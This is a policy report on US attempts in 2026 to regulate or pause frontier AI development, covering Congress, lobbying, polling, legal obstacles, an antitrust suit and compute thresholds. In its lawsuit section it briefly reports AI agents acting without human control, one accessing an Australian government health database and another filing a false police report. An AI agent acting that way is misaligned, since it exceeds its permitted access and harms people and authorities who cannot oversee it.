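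The warnings intensified in early September, when several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI spoke publicly about existential risks from their companies' products. On 11 September, *Scoop* (Solender, 2026) revealed a letter urging Johnson to cancel the recess because of AI. Representative Sam Liccardo of California had drafted the letter, which asked the House to stay until it had made progress on bipartisan safeguards. *Action, not vacation* (Stan, 2026) reported that 107 House Democrats had made the request by 17 September.

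On 12 September Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, which Sam Altman and Elon Musk also backed. Rahm Emanuel, once Barack Obama's chief of staff, told the Associated Press that no industry or chief executive had ever asked him for regulation. Members of both parties told the agency that they expected nothing to pass. *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Senator Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, who listed Congress's other unfinished work and asked, "So you think we're going to get AI done?"

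Johnson rejected government limits. He told reporters on 15 September that companies "can self-police" and added, "If they want to slow it down, they should." He ruled out a moratorium because, he said, the United States would lose its advantage over China. His advice overlooks the competitive pressure that many insiders had cited when they asked for government help.

Trump went further and called the danger a "hoax". He wrote on 14 September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies. The export controls on Anthropic's models had shown that the government did have powers over AI companies, but those powers set no safety standard.

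Republican senators were less dismissive, though no closer to a vote. According to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), Majority Leader John Thune was working on a bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, but wasn't sure it would get "any traction". John Barrasso, the party's second-ranking senator, saw no solution ready for a vote. Cruz hoped to hold a committee session on AI if the two parties could agree. Thom Tillis of North Carolina rejected the word "hoax" but wanted the industry to work out its own rules first, after which Congress could make some of them law.

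Josh Hawley was the most impatient. He and Richard Blumenthal wrote to the leadership asking for a vote on their testing bill, arguing that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough." Another Republican, John Kennedy of Louisiana, planned a bill requiring developers to include a way to shut their systems down, as Lieu's House bill would. Some Republicans were interested in safety legislation, but their interest was spread over several bills, and none of these senators controlled which bills came to a vote.

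Axios's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) notes that the parties tend to cooperate after crises, as they did on infrastructure and semiconductors after the pandemic. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, told the Associated Press that Congress never acts "until we have a holy heck moment". The July breach alarmed people who follow AI, but it hurt nobody, and most voters probably noticed no effect on their own lives.

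The House left for about six weeks. By 28 September, the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the election was a "relatively toothless" one about electricity costs, according to News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026). The next day Trump and six company leaders signed the voluntary White House accord, which Republicans could cite as action on AI without holding a vote.

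### Money and company-written bills

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its early backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It is a super PAC, which can spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. It supports candidates who want a light national framework for AI and opposes what it calls a patchwork of state laws. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards.

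Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, accused AI companies in March of "buying up influence ahead of the midterms". She predicted that Democrats who took their money would lose the public's trust (WCBM). Leading the Future's backers can reply that they are arguing openly for a national policy, and Anthropic can reply that it is countering a much larger sum from the other side. Both replies are reasonable, but in making them the backers and Anthropic concede that candidates now have to consider which AI company might spend money against them.

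Companies also lobby against each other. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, met Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, in February 2026. Warren then announced a bill with Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, to ban sales of certain AI chips to China, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban* (2026) reported. Nvidia, which stood to make as much as $50 billion in a year from AI chip sales to China, had fought an earlier set of limits with what *Nvidia comes out swinging as Congress weighs limits on China* called an "unconventional lobbying blitz". Nvidia argued that those limits would restrict competition to solve a nonexistent problem, and portrayed them as the work of left-wing "A.I. doomers", although Republicans had proposed them.

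One charge of regulatory capture against large developers is that they want rules so burdensome that smaller rivals can't comply. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" that was harming startups. Amodei replied that Anthropic had supported exempting smaller companies, and that the California safety law it endorsed puts its main duties only on large developers. That is a good answer for the laws passed so far, but it would be weaker if Congress required a licence to train any powerful model, because startups would then need lawyers and evaluators before they had customers.

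There is more evidence for the opposite charge, that companies support mild rules to head off strict ones. New York legislators dropped mandatory outside evaluations from the RAISE Act after what CSIS calls "fierce opposition". None of the later bills in New York, California, Illinois and Michigan includes the kill switch from California's vetoed bill. OpenAI's blueprint and Anthropic's leaked draft would both give the government less power to stop a model than the FRONTIER Act would. Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws, in wording that the company later called "not precise enough" and promised to change.

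Companies can fairly say that legislators need their help, since few people outside the laboratories know how developers train and test a model. In Newsweek, Amodei promises to advocate strong guardrails at both state and federal level. Industries also routinely send Congress draft bills. One sensible test of such a draft is what it would require of the company that wrote it beyond what the company already does. Mandatory audits would require something new of some companies. A power to block models only after officials prove in court that a catastrophe is imminent would rarely constrain the company that proposed it.

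Money and lobbying probably explain why the bills are mild better than they explain why Congress hasn't voted on them. In September, the heads of three leading AI companies were publicly asking for a slowdown, and the Republican leadership refused.

### What do Americans want?

Newsweek cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% of Americans thought the United States should establish safety guardrails for AI systems, and 74% did not trust the leaders of AI companies. More than half expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. The article does not give the exact questions or the sample size, so the figures are best treated as a rough guide to public opinion.

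Gallup surveyed 3,128 adults in spring 2025, and 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly". Only 9% preferred developing AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. In a Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 adults that autumn, 64% thought that superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it was proven safe and controllable. The institute campaigns for a prohibition and chose the question, but 64% is too large a share to dismiss for that reason alone.

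None of this shows whether the public supports a pause. "Guardrails" could mean a yearly report, a government test before release, or a ban. A senator who voted for any of these could claim to agree with the 91%, and so could Trump, who called himself a guardrail. Support was lower in the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, where 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development. The two polls asked different questions of different people, so comparing them gives only a rough idea of how much support falls when a question mentions speed. A fair question about a pause would have to specify what stops, for how long, and what happens if China continues, and support would probably change with each detail.

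Legislators also care how strongly voters feel. More than half of midterm voters told exit pollsters that AI and data centres were a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026). The subject had barely featured in earlier elections. However, the question combined AI with data centres, so it also counted people who were angry about their electricity bills. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, 2026) says that AI was rarely the headline issue of the campaign. The result gives Democrats a good reason to act on AI, but it does not show that voters want frontier training to stop.

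### What the new majorities plan

In a letter of 19 November, Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, asked the candidates for majority leader for a "day-one plan" on AI (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). He wanted it to cover outside evaluation, cyberattacks and biological risks, and suggested that the party consider banning recursive self-improvement. He wrote that Democrats could hold as many as 56 Senate seats after winning in places such as Kansas, Mississippi and Texas.

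Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who is challenging Chuck Schumer of New York for Senate majority leader, answered within days with a plan for AI. He proposes passing bipartisan bills on safety, affordability and national security, setting up a bipartisan joint committee, and strengthening existing committees' oversight (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader battle*). The safety bills would require independent evaluation of leading AI companies and make developers liable for their products. Van Hollen also wants to change the procedures of the Senate, which he says "moves like a glacier" (Popli, 2026, *Van Hollen Puts AI at Center of His Challenge to Schumer*).

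In the House, Lieu's commission promised in June to give the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, a framework by the end of the year. Lieu has also privately proposed a bipartisan select committee. The new House caucus on AI safety could supply some Republican support. One of its founders, George Whitesides, wants "smart, targeted solutions" and calls the choice between doing nothing and banning AI a false one, so the caucus is more likely to provide votes for testing rules than for the Sanders-Casar bill.

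Several of these plans begin with a new committee, as does Senator Slotkin's. Senator Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico had called for a Senate select committee in September (*Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*, Keith, 2026). Either chamber can create a select committee without Trump's approval, so this is one of the easiest things for Democrats to deliver, but it could take up much of 2027. Schumer held many of the Senate's AI meetings behind closed doors in 2023, which Hickok and Rotenberg consider a serious mistake. Axios' *Inside Democrats' emerging AI playbook* (2025) noted that Democrats did little about AI guardrails when they last controlled Congress.

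Trump's tone has softened a little. Reuters reported in early November that he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China (*Trump says AI risks can be managed*). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but also that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*). He might therefore sign a modest testing law. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, hopes the threat of a veto will push Congress towards light-touch rules (Londoño, 2026, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy*).

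With 56 seats, Democrats would need four Republican senators to end debate on a bill. To override a veto, they would need 11, as well as two-thirds of the House. Hawley, Kennedy and Tillis showed some interest in safety rules, but Tillis is retiring. Changing the Senate's rules could remove the 60-vote requirement, but the president could still veto the bill. Democrats could instead attach a testing requirement to the defence bill, which Trump would find harder to veto. A new department or a general halt would be much harder to include there than a narrow provision.

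On their own, the new majorities can summon chief executives, demand documents and force votes, but a pause would need far more agreement than they have shown so far. Sanders and Slotkin want a pause, while the plan Van Hollen released in November relies on evaluation and liability.

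## Which legal limits could delay or block the rules?

No existing American law clearly lets the president or an agency halt frontier AI development, so a pause would almost certainly need a new statute. Companies could challenge the statute and any rules agencies wrote under it. A temporary limit on the size of training runs would probably survive those challenges, but a vague permanent ban on dangerous abilities might not.

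### Could the president order a halt today?

In September 2026, President Trump said the government already had enough power over AI companies, citing the Defense Production Act and other national security laws. *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (Phillips, 2026) reports experts' warnings that nobody had tested these laws on frontier models. Nuala O'Connor, a specialist in technology governance, told Newsweek in December that it was uncertain whether any legal mechanism existed for an industry-wide pause.

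The most detailed survey of these powers is *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024), written for the Institute for Law & AI. It concludes that existing laws could not support a full system for tracking and licensing frontier AI, though several could support part of one.

| Power | What it permits | Could it stop training inside the United States? |
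|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, Title I | Putting defence orders first, and directing who gets materials and services | Perhaps, by withholding chips, but this would be unprecedented |
| Defense Production Act, Title VII | Demanding information, and approving voluntary agreements between companies | Only if the companies agreed |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Blocking transactions that involve a foreign country or national | Only if a foreign party was involved |
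| Export controls | Requiring a licence before foreigners receive certain technology | Not directly, but they could exclude foreign staff |
| Communications Act, section 606(c) | Seizing or shutting down certain electronic devices in an emergency | Perhaps, but courts would probably reject it |

The Defense Production Act dates from the Korean War, when the government used it to ration aluminium and copper. In theory, officials could use it to give chips only to companies that met safety conditions. They could also order other companies to put different work ahead of dangerous models. Bullock and colleagues think either step would be an extraordinarily aggressive use of the act, because no president has used the power to allocate resources since the Cold War.

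In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act unless Anthropic dropped its limits on military uses of its models. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein thought that the act's broad wording slightly favoured the government, but that a demand becomes harder to defend the further it goes beyond priority access to existing products. By that reasoning, an order to stop making new products would be much harder to defend.

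Lawyers disagree about whether the Defense Production Act even lets the government demand safety information. President Biden used it in 2023 to make developers report their training runs and test results. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, argued that this exceeded the president's authority. Bullock and colleagues disagreed, arguing that testing a product for dangerous flaws is part of manufacturing it. They have the better argument on reporting, but it doesn't justify a general halt. Most of the act is also temporary, and Phillips reported that those parts were due to expire in December 2026.

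The emergency economic powers let the president regulate or prohibit transactions involving foreign countries or nationals, but only after declaring an emergency that comes at least substantially from abroad. Bullock and colleagues suggest that the government might require a safety evaluation before an American laboratory sold subscriptions overseas. This would give companies a strong reason to accept testing, but it would not stop them from training a model in the United States for American customers. The law also exempts "informational materials", and it is unclear whether model weights qualify.

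### What export controls have already done

Export controls have had the most effect so far. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to cut off foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. It had 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June.

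The department could act so fast because an "is informed" letter to a company imposes a licence requirement immediately. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model.

The legal basis for the June order was not public. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found weaknesses in the likely basis, export law. When customers use a model over the internet, its weights stay on the company's servers, and export law has not traditionally treated remote use of software as an export. The House had passed a bill in January to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that many members thought the existing law didn't cover it. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, but Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued over its loss of access.

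Export controls on model weights could slow training indirectly by denying foreign researchers access to the weights. Rozenshtein points out that those researchers might include the people needed to fix the danger. The controls also generally exempt anything a company has already published, so they would do little about a model whose weights anyone can download.

In practice, the threat of another order may be enough to control releases. Two weeks after the June letter, OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and the delay ended with official approval in July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) notes that Trump's order of 2 June expressly disclaimed mandatory licensing. According to Just Security, courts would quickly stop a licensing scheme that had no plausible basis in statute.

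Companies accepted these delays because they were short and because they valued a good relationship with the government. A company that expected to lose a year of training would have much more reason to sue. Export controls might therefore support a pause of a few weeks in an emergency, but a longer one would need a stronger legal basis.

### How long does rulemaking take?

Suppose Congress did pass a law telling an agency to write safety standards. The agency would normally have to follow the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, along with later requirements:

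1. The agency drafts a rule and its reasons. The White House reviews important drafts, usually for up to 90 days.
2. It publishes the draft and takes public comments, often for 30 to 60 days.
3. It answers the significant objections, revises the rule and sends important ones back to the White House for another review.
4. It publishes the final rule, which normally takes effect at least 30 days later, or 60 days for a major rule.
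5. Opponents can sue, and a court can suspend the rule during the case or strike it down at the end.

In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, studied 16 rules and found that they took about four years on average to complete. The quickest took about one year and the slowest nearly 14. The sample was not random, but it suggests that the FRONTIER Act's 180-day deadline for its first requirements is ambitious. Two full White House reviews would take up all 180 days, leaving no time to read public comments.

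Agencies can skip the comment stage if they have "good cause", for example because waiting would endanger the public. They then issue an interim final rule, which applies while they take comments. Courts read this exception narrowly, and an agency that has spent months preparing a rule will struggle to explain why it couldn't also have asked for comments. Export controls are largely exempt from the ordinary procedure. Bullock and colleagues note that the Commerce Department extended its chip controls in October 2023 through an interim rule that took effect within days.

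Congress could write a faster process into a new AI law. The law could order the agency to issue interim standards within, say, 90 days, and to replace them within two years, after full public comment. It could also send all challenges to one appeals court and set a short deadline for filing. The interim standards would be less carefully checked, since outsiders often find mistakes in draft rules, but the agency could correct the mistakes in the second version.

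If a pause ends when the rules are ready and a court later strikes them down, developers would be working without the standards that had justified letting them restart. If the pause instead resumed automatically, one company's lawsuit could halt development across the industry, including its own. The law should specify what happens in this situation. Keeping the interim standards in force until the agency repaired the rules seems the least disruptive choice.

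### Why vague powers are risky

Two Supreme Court decisions have made it harder for agencies to rely on broadly worded laws. One of them, *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), concerned the Clean Air Act, which requires the Environmental Protection Agency to base power-plant emission limits on the "best system of emission reduction". The agency had read this as letting it push the industry from coal towards gas and renewable energy. The Court rejected that reading under the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency to point to clear authorisation from Congress when it claims a power of vast economic and political significance.

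A general halt to frontier AI would surely be significant enough to trigger the major questions doctrine. Rozenshtein notes that the doctrine came up again when the Supreme Court struck down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs, which relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. *Kicking the Tires* (2026), by Ball and Frazier, concludes that none of the obvious laws would let the president require even a government review of models before release, and proposes a voluntary testing period instead.

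*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended a 40-year-old rule that courts should accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges now decide for themselves what the statute means. The case arose because a law let the government place observers on fishing boats but didn't clearly require herring crews to pay for them. Embedded evaluators in AI companies could lead to almost the same dispute, so a law requiring them should specify who pays.

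Courts can block even emergency rules if the agency lacks clear authority to issue them. In November 2021 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration used an emergency procedure to order large employers to require Covid vaccination or regular testing. The Supreme Court blocked the order about ten weeks later because the agency's power over workplace dangers did not clearly extend to a general public health measure.

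A new statute could avoid most of this trouble by spelling out four things:

- which activities the agency may stop, naming training, internal use and release separately;
- which developers and models the power covers, and whether the agency may change the thresholds;
- what the agency must find before it acts, and how long a halt can last;
- which technical terms the agency may define for itself.

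The last item matters because, under *Loper Bright*, Congress can still explicitly give an agency discretion. Congress must also provide some guiding principle when it delegates power, but the Court has rarely struck down a law for lacking one. In 2025 it rejected such a challenge to a telephone subsidy programme.

The FRONTIER Act does much of this for orders against single models. Another House bill would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems that it considers capable of "catastrophic harm", as Law360 reported in July in *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. Frazier (2026) argues in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that such proposals leave it dangerously unclear who would act, what they would shut off and when they would be justified. If the bill is as unclear as Frazier suggests, judges would have to answer those questions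 during an emergency.

### Is training a model a form of speech?

The First Amendment protects speech, and courts held in the 1990s that this protection could cover computer code. In the best-known case, a federal appeals court struck down export rules that stopped a mathematician from publishing encryption software, though it later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. Bullock and colleagues think a ban on publishing an AI model could face a similar challenge, on the grounds that it would restrict speech in advance.

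AI companies could go further and argue that training itself is expressive, because they choose what a model will and won't say. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognised that a platform's choices about which posts to show can be protected expression, although several justices questioned how far this extends to algorithms. In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), the legal scholars Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued that the law should generally protect what AI systems produce, partly because people have a right to receive information and to use AI to express themselves. On this view, a halt to new models would burden millions of speakers and listeners, most of whom have done nothing dangerous.

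Peter Salib argues the opposite in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024). He says that a particular chatbot answer doesn't express the developer's opinion, because the developer built the chatbot to be able to produce almost any sentence, and that the AI system itself has no constitutional rights. Bullock and colleagues add that model weights may be easier to restrict than source code, because people can't read weights and their only function is to make a computer do something.

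The government's best defence of a pause against a First Amendment challenge is that a compute threshold applies regardless of what a model outputs. Courts usually uphold that kind of law if it serves an important purpose and doesn't burden much more speech than necessary. In January 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that would ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, even though the app had about 170 million American users. A temporary cap on the largest training runs would probably survive too if it left existing models available. A rule against models that provide certain information about weapons is more vulnerable to challenge because it depends on content, though the government also has very strong reasons for it.

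Disclosure rules could also be challenged for forcing companies to express opinions. Governments can usually make a company publish plain facts about its own product. But in 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech and misinformation, because this forced them to give opinions on controversial subjects. An AI company could argue that a judgment about which catastrophes are plausible is also an opinion. The state could reply that a risk assessment describes the company's own tests and safeguards, like the side effects a drug company must disclose. This reply is persuasive for test results but weaker for forecasts about human extinction. Lawmakers could reduce the legal risk by having companies send the more speculative material to regulators in confidence.

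### Would companies be owed compensation?

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use, and a regulation can count as a taking if it restricts the use of property severely enough. A company that could no longer train AI on its $50 billion of chips would have an obvious reason to seek compensation.

In the closest precedent, a planning agency stopped nearly all building on sensitive land around Lake Tahoe for 32 months in the early 1980s while it prepared a plan to protect the water. Landowners demanded compensation, but in 2002 the Supreme Court ruled that the moratorium was not automatically a taking of property, which would have required compensation. Courts instead have to weigh the economic damage, the owner's reasonable expectations and the nature of the government's action. The Court also suggested that a moratorium of more than a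 year might deserve "special skepticism".

That decision favours a pause with a clear end. The companies could keep selling existing models and using their chips to run them, so their property would keep much of its value. They have also warned for years that AI might need strict regulation, which makes it harder for them to claim they never expected it. They would have a stronger case against a permanent ban on possessing models they had already built, because that could destroy the models' value to them. The government would reply that it may forbid dangerous property without paying for it, as Kansas did with breweries in the 19th century.

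Even a successful claim would usually lead to payment rather than stop the pause, but the amount could be large enough to worry Congress.

### When is a definition too vague?

Due process requires a criminal law to give people fair notice of what it forbids. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a sentencing clause covering crimes that involved a "serious potential risk" of injury, because judges had no reliable way to decide which crimes qualified. The Sanders-Casar bill, under which violators could go to prison, has a similar weakness in its phrase "could lead to" superintelligence.

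Supporters have some good answers to the vagueness objection. The defendants would be sophisticated companies with large legal departments, and judges are more tolerant of vague wording when a law punishes only people who knew what they were doing. The Court in *Johnson* objected mainly to making judges imagine a typical version of a crime, and it accepted that juries can assess the risk of real conduct. However, nobody has seen an AI system become superintelligent, so a jury would have little experience to draw on. The threshold of 10^25 operations in the bill's pause is far less open to a vagueness challenge. Congress could also have an agency define each dangerous trait by a published test, and punish only companies that continued after a formal warning.

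xAI raised all three kinds of constitutional objection when it sued California in December 2025 over the state's law on disclosing training data. It argued that the law forced it to speak, took its trade secrets and was too vague. A federal AI law with many separate duties would almost certainly attract a suit of the same type.

### Why can't the companies just agree to slow down?

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade unreasonably, and an agreement to produce less is a classic example. If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to delay their next models by three months, customers would be left with a worse product for longer while paying the same price. Customers can sue for three times their losses, and the government can prosecute executives in serious cases.

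Good intentions are not a complete defence for competitors accused of breaking US antitrust law. In the 1970s an association of professional engineers banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978 because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the major American carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that reduced pollution, and they settled the case. An AI slowdown would have a better purpose than the carmakers' alleged agreement, but it would also involve rivals agreeing to hold back a technology.

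Companies can still share information about dangerous flaws and work on common safety tests. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, thinks they have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). Antitrust law poses the greatest difficulty for agreements on the speed of AI development. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors in November whether the law should treat coordinated delays as ordinary safety cooperation or whether they need special protection.

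AI companies that coordinate a slowdown risk antitrust lawsuits. By 21 September, nine days after Dario Amodei called for a slowdown and other executives backed him, a lawsuit had accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI division and Google of illegally coordinating to slow development, potentially harming paid subscribers (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). Similar public statements alone don't prove an agreement, so the plaintiffs will need more evidence than Amodei's essay and the other executives' replies. Amodei had acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

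AI companies then asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption. The administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep out competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and an exemption that would let them agree on limits (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

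The critics are right to worry that a broad exemption could let today's leading companies agree to stop competing on price, or set limits that only affect a rival who is catching up. But Ferguson's suspicion seems misplaced in one respect. A company that sincerely wanted a slowdown would have good reason to ask for both regulation and an exemption, because regulation might take years and an agreement could start sooner.

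Existing law offers a narrower route. Under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, companies that follow a voluntary agreement approved by the president have a defence against antitrust suits. Bullock and colleagues suggest that such agreements could cover a pause or an agreed pace for increasing the size of training runs. The government used the section in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. Officials supervise the meetings, and the section will not expire when most of the act does. The main obstacle is that Trump, who wants the industry to move faster, would have to approve any agreement to slow it down.

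Antitrust law is an obstacle to a voluntary slowdown, which is an argument for a compulsory one. If a statute orders every frontier developer to wait 60 days, the companies can comply without agreeing with each other on anything. They may also lobby together for such a statute, because the courts have long protected joint petitions to the government.

### The lawsuit to stop frontier development

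On 12 November 2026, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that the four nonprofits want a California judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models. Congress had not imposed such a halt when they sued.

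The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and lets judges order a company to stop them. The plaintiffs list five practices they consider unlawful, including recursive self-improvement and developing superintelligence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

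Much of the evidence comes from the companies. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". It also cites a filing in which Anthropic told investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The complaint then describes recent cases in which agents acted without human control. One agent accessed an Australian government health database, and another sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

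These statements make it awkward for the companies to call the danger imaginary, but the plaintiffs still have to show that the conduct breaks the law. Hacking can violate computer crime statutes, so the plaintiffs have a reasonable argument about particular incidents. No statute forbids recursive self-improvement, and a judge may hesitate to call it unlawful just because it might cause a disaster later.

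The plaintiffs also have to show that they lost money or property, a condition that California voters added in 2004. The state's Supreme Court made this easier for nonprofits in 2023, when it accepted that staff time spent countering a harmful practice can count as such a loss. California judges can also refuse to grant an order that would make them do a regulator's job. The companies will surely argue that deciding when AI is safe enough to develop is a job for a regulator.

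A complete halt therefore looks unlikely. A narrower order is more plausible, such as one requiring a company to keep the agents it is testing off the internet. It would bind only the companies in the case, and the judge would have to decide what evidence would justify lifting it. Even without an order, the suit could be useful because the plaintiffs may obtain internal safety documents that no current law makes public. As of 13 November, no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled on the claims.

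## Can a rule be written for abilities that are hard to measure?

A court can punish a company for breaking a safety rule only if somebody can prove the violation. Legislators faced a similar problem with drunk drivers. Dangerous driving is hard to prove, so they made it illegal to drive with more than a certain amount of alcohol in the blood. The limit is crude, but drivers know roughly how to stay under it, and two police officers will get nearly the same reading. A given amount of alcohol also impairs people about as much now as it did forty years ago.

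A rule on dangerous AI needs a measurable stand-in for danger. The main candidates are training compute, performance on particular dangerous tasks, a combined score on many benchmarks, and the share of AI research that AI systems do. Inspectors could measure all of these, some much more easily than others, but the relationship between each measurement and safety keeps changing as the technology improves.

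### Compute thresholds

Most frontier AI laws and bills use a compute threshold at one of two levels:

| Threshold | Laws already passed | Bills and proposals |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations | EU AI Act (upper tier) | The pause in the Sanders-Casar bill |
| 10^26 operations | California, New York and Illinois | Great American AI Act, FRONTIER Act |

Caputo (2025) pointed out in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that such laws largely assume developers make models more capable by scaling up pretraining. Companies were already turning to other methods, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers.

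Better algorithms weaken the assumption further. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) give a central estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about sixfold a year. They estimated how much compute alone improves a model by comparing models that Meta had trained at different sizes with the same methods, then attributed the industry's remaining progress to better methods.

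Suppose a model takes 10^26 operations to train today, and the number needed to match it falls sixfold each year. A developer could then match it with about 1.7 × 10^25 operations after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two. The newer model would be just as capable, but a law with a threshold of 10^26 would not cover it. After about 15 months, a threshold of 10^25 would not cover an equally capable model either.

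The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues had suitable data on only three families of models, and their estimates ranged from no improvement to a fiftyfold fall each year. At the fiftyfold rate, lowering the threshold tenfold would gain regulators only seven months. The calculation may also overstate the problem. Some new methods help large training runs much more than small ones, as Davidson (2026) discusses in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, so a small developer may not get the full benefit of a gain measured at the frontier.

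More direct evidence came in December 2026, when Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) adds that public estimates had typically been too high. The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to a clarification quoted in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). A commenter there, Vladimir Nesov, notes that because the disclosure covers only "most" models, the largest, such as Mythos, may have used more. The 10^26 threshold may therefore still cover some of the strongest models, but it misses others that a safety law would be expected to reach.

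Anthropic's Sam McCandlish also thinks that relying on the 10^26 FLOPs threshold alone left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs for large developers, although it expects the change to affect it more than most of its competitors because it thinks it trains more efficiently.

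Lowering the threshold to 10^25 seems right, but it delays the problem by only about 15 months if the sixfold estimate holds. It would also cover models about as large as GPT-4, which is no longer considered especially dangerous. That drawback is tolerable where a law applies only to large companies, as the main duties in the three state laws do, because the lower threshold would then cover more models but few new companies.

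### Tests of dangerous abilities

A capability threshold is closer to what legislators care about. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how developers specify in advance which abilities would be intolerable without safeguards. One example is the ability to help people with basic technical training make and use a biological weapon. Researchers can test for this by asking novices to simulate the main steps of an attack, some with the model's help and some without, and comparing how many in each group succeed.

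A legislator would still have to choose a threshold. Imagine that 4 of 40 novices succeed without the model and 8 of 40 succeed with it. The success rate has doubled, but a difference of four people could easily arise by chance. The developer could call the result inconclusive and an official could want to hold the model back, both in good faith. A larger trial would help, but it would take more time and money for every new model.

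Developers also can't run such a test until they have trained the model, so the law should give them a way to report a surprising result.

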